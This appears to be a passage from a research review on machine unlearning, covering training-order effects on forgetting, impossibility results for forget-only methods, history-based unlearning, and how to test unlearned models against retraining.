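Unequal forget scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure how much a model's log-likelihood changed rather than its final value. Suppose a retrained model gives refusals a log-likelihood of −10, and two original models start at −2 and −6. To match the retrained model, the first must fall by 8 and the second by 4, so very different scores would be correct. The models with nearly identical starting predictions avoid this problem because they needed similar changes.

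Some of the variation could also come from training seeds. Fine-tuning one version of the 8-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on four H100 GPUs, so the team could not give confidence intervals for every model. They used four seeds for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its 95% intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then widened, so the early differences between orders are more reliable than the later ones.

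In a smaller experiment, training order also affected which responses unlearning made unlikely. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers. They tried all six training orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the unsafe wordings. In the two orders that began with that wording, the other unsafe wording also became unlikely. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording became unlikely.

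The study calls the broader result "deep forgetting" and the narrower one "superficial forgetting". Deep forgetting is better for safety because the model stops giving the unsafe answer in either wording. But the second wording was in the retain set, so a retrained model would still have learned it. Deep forgetting therefore probably removed too much by the standard of retraining equivalence.

### When the trained model lacks the necessary information

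Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, cite the 2025 study and prove a broader impossibility result. It covers any method that receives only the trained model and the forget set, whether or not the method uses gradients, and it doesn't depend on training in stages.

Two datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, suppose a regression model estimates one number for a category by adding the labels and dividing by one more than the number of examples. One dataset has a +1 and a −1 in the category, and another has two of each. Both give an estimate of 0. After someone deletes a +1, retraining gives −1/2 for the first dataset and −1/4 for the second. An unlearning method that uses only the 0 and the deleted example has the same input in both cases, so it can't match retraining in both.

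For such a method to work, the model would have to store more about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more for a simple classifier that keeps only one boundary point. In an illustrative case with 100 examples drawn from 102,400 possible points, their formula gives 10 bits of information for the ordinary model, whereas a model that supports near-exact deletion of up to 50 examples needs about 500 bits.

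These are worst-case results, since the guarantee must hold for every dataset and every permitted deletion. A method can still succeed in a particular case if the model and the forget set contain enough information to work out the retrained result. The paper leaves open how these limits apply to large modern networks.

### Methods outside the theorem

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: working without knowing the training order, using only gradients from the forget set, and matching retraining. The original theorem therefore doesn't cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training as SISA does, or use other information to certify a result.

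Yu later extended the theorem to local methods with a penalty based on the retain set, a proof described in the abstract of her master's thesis, which Princeton University (2026) announced in April. According to the abstract, the divergence also violates the (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning. Under that definition, two unlearned populations with no overlap cannot both match one retrained population. With ε = 0.1, at least one comparison would need a δ of about 0.48 or more, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

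Another way around the theorem is to store information about each training stage. Hu and colleagues record how each stage changed the weights and how sharply the loss curved there, and use these records to estimate the effect of removing a stage. They add random noise so that the published model meets the formal definition. In their experiment, they divided CIFAR-100 into 30 training stages and updated only the last three layers of a pretrained network.

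Before adding noise, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights was about 0.009 with full records, 0.045 when the method discarded older records, and 0.084 with no records. Unlearning with full records took 269 to 284 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining. The order of the deletion requests also affected the error. With the more detailed of two kinds of record, the final error was about twice as large when requests reached back before an earlier deletion as when requests for the same stages came in a more orderly sequence. These results support keeping a record of training history, but the experiments used a small image classifier and compared weights instead of predictions.

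Researchers disagree about what to do when none of these options is available. Yu and colleagues call for rethinking the definition of unlearning when a model's history is hard to obtain. *Position* argues that difficulty is no reason to change the definition, and that a developer who can't retrain should justify a substitute baseline or claim a different goal, such as preventing disclosure. The impossibility results don't settle this dispute, because they establish limits on what certain methods can achieve but don't show that retraining is the wrong standard.

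### Testing a model with an unknown history

To compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, a tester must choose an order for the retained stages. Three retained stages allow six orders, and each may produce different predictions. If the true order is unknown, the tester can measure disagreement separately against each plausible order, with a seed baseline for each. A single baseline that combines all the orders would usually be higher and could hide a failure to match retraining.

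A trained model may contain some evidence of the order in which it was trained. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six stages and examined its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In each of the four runs shown, the average activations for the six stages lay along a line in training order. A tester with access to activations might therefore be able to narrow down the possible orders, although the study doesn't test whether this improves unlearning.

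A researcher who controls the training can check for dependence on order without retraining any models. They place the forget stage early in one group of models and late in another, keep the retained stages in the same order, use several seeds, and unlearn every model in the same way. They then compare the two groups using the corrected disagreement defined earlier. If it is clearly above zero, at least one group doesn't match retraining, because retraining without the forget stage would be the same for both. A result of zero doesn't show that unlearning succeeded, since both groups could have failed in the same way.

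Testing several positions in the training order matters because many unlearning experiments delete data the model has just learned. In TOFU, for example, unlearning directly follows fine-tuning on the invented authors. The recency effect suggests that the same number of unlearning steps could remove too much from a model that was trained further before the deletion request.
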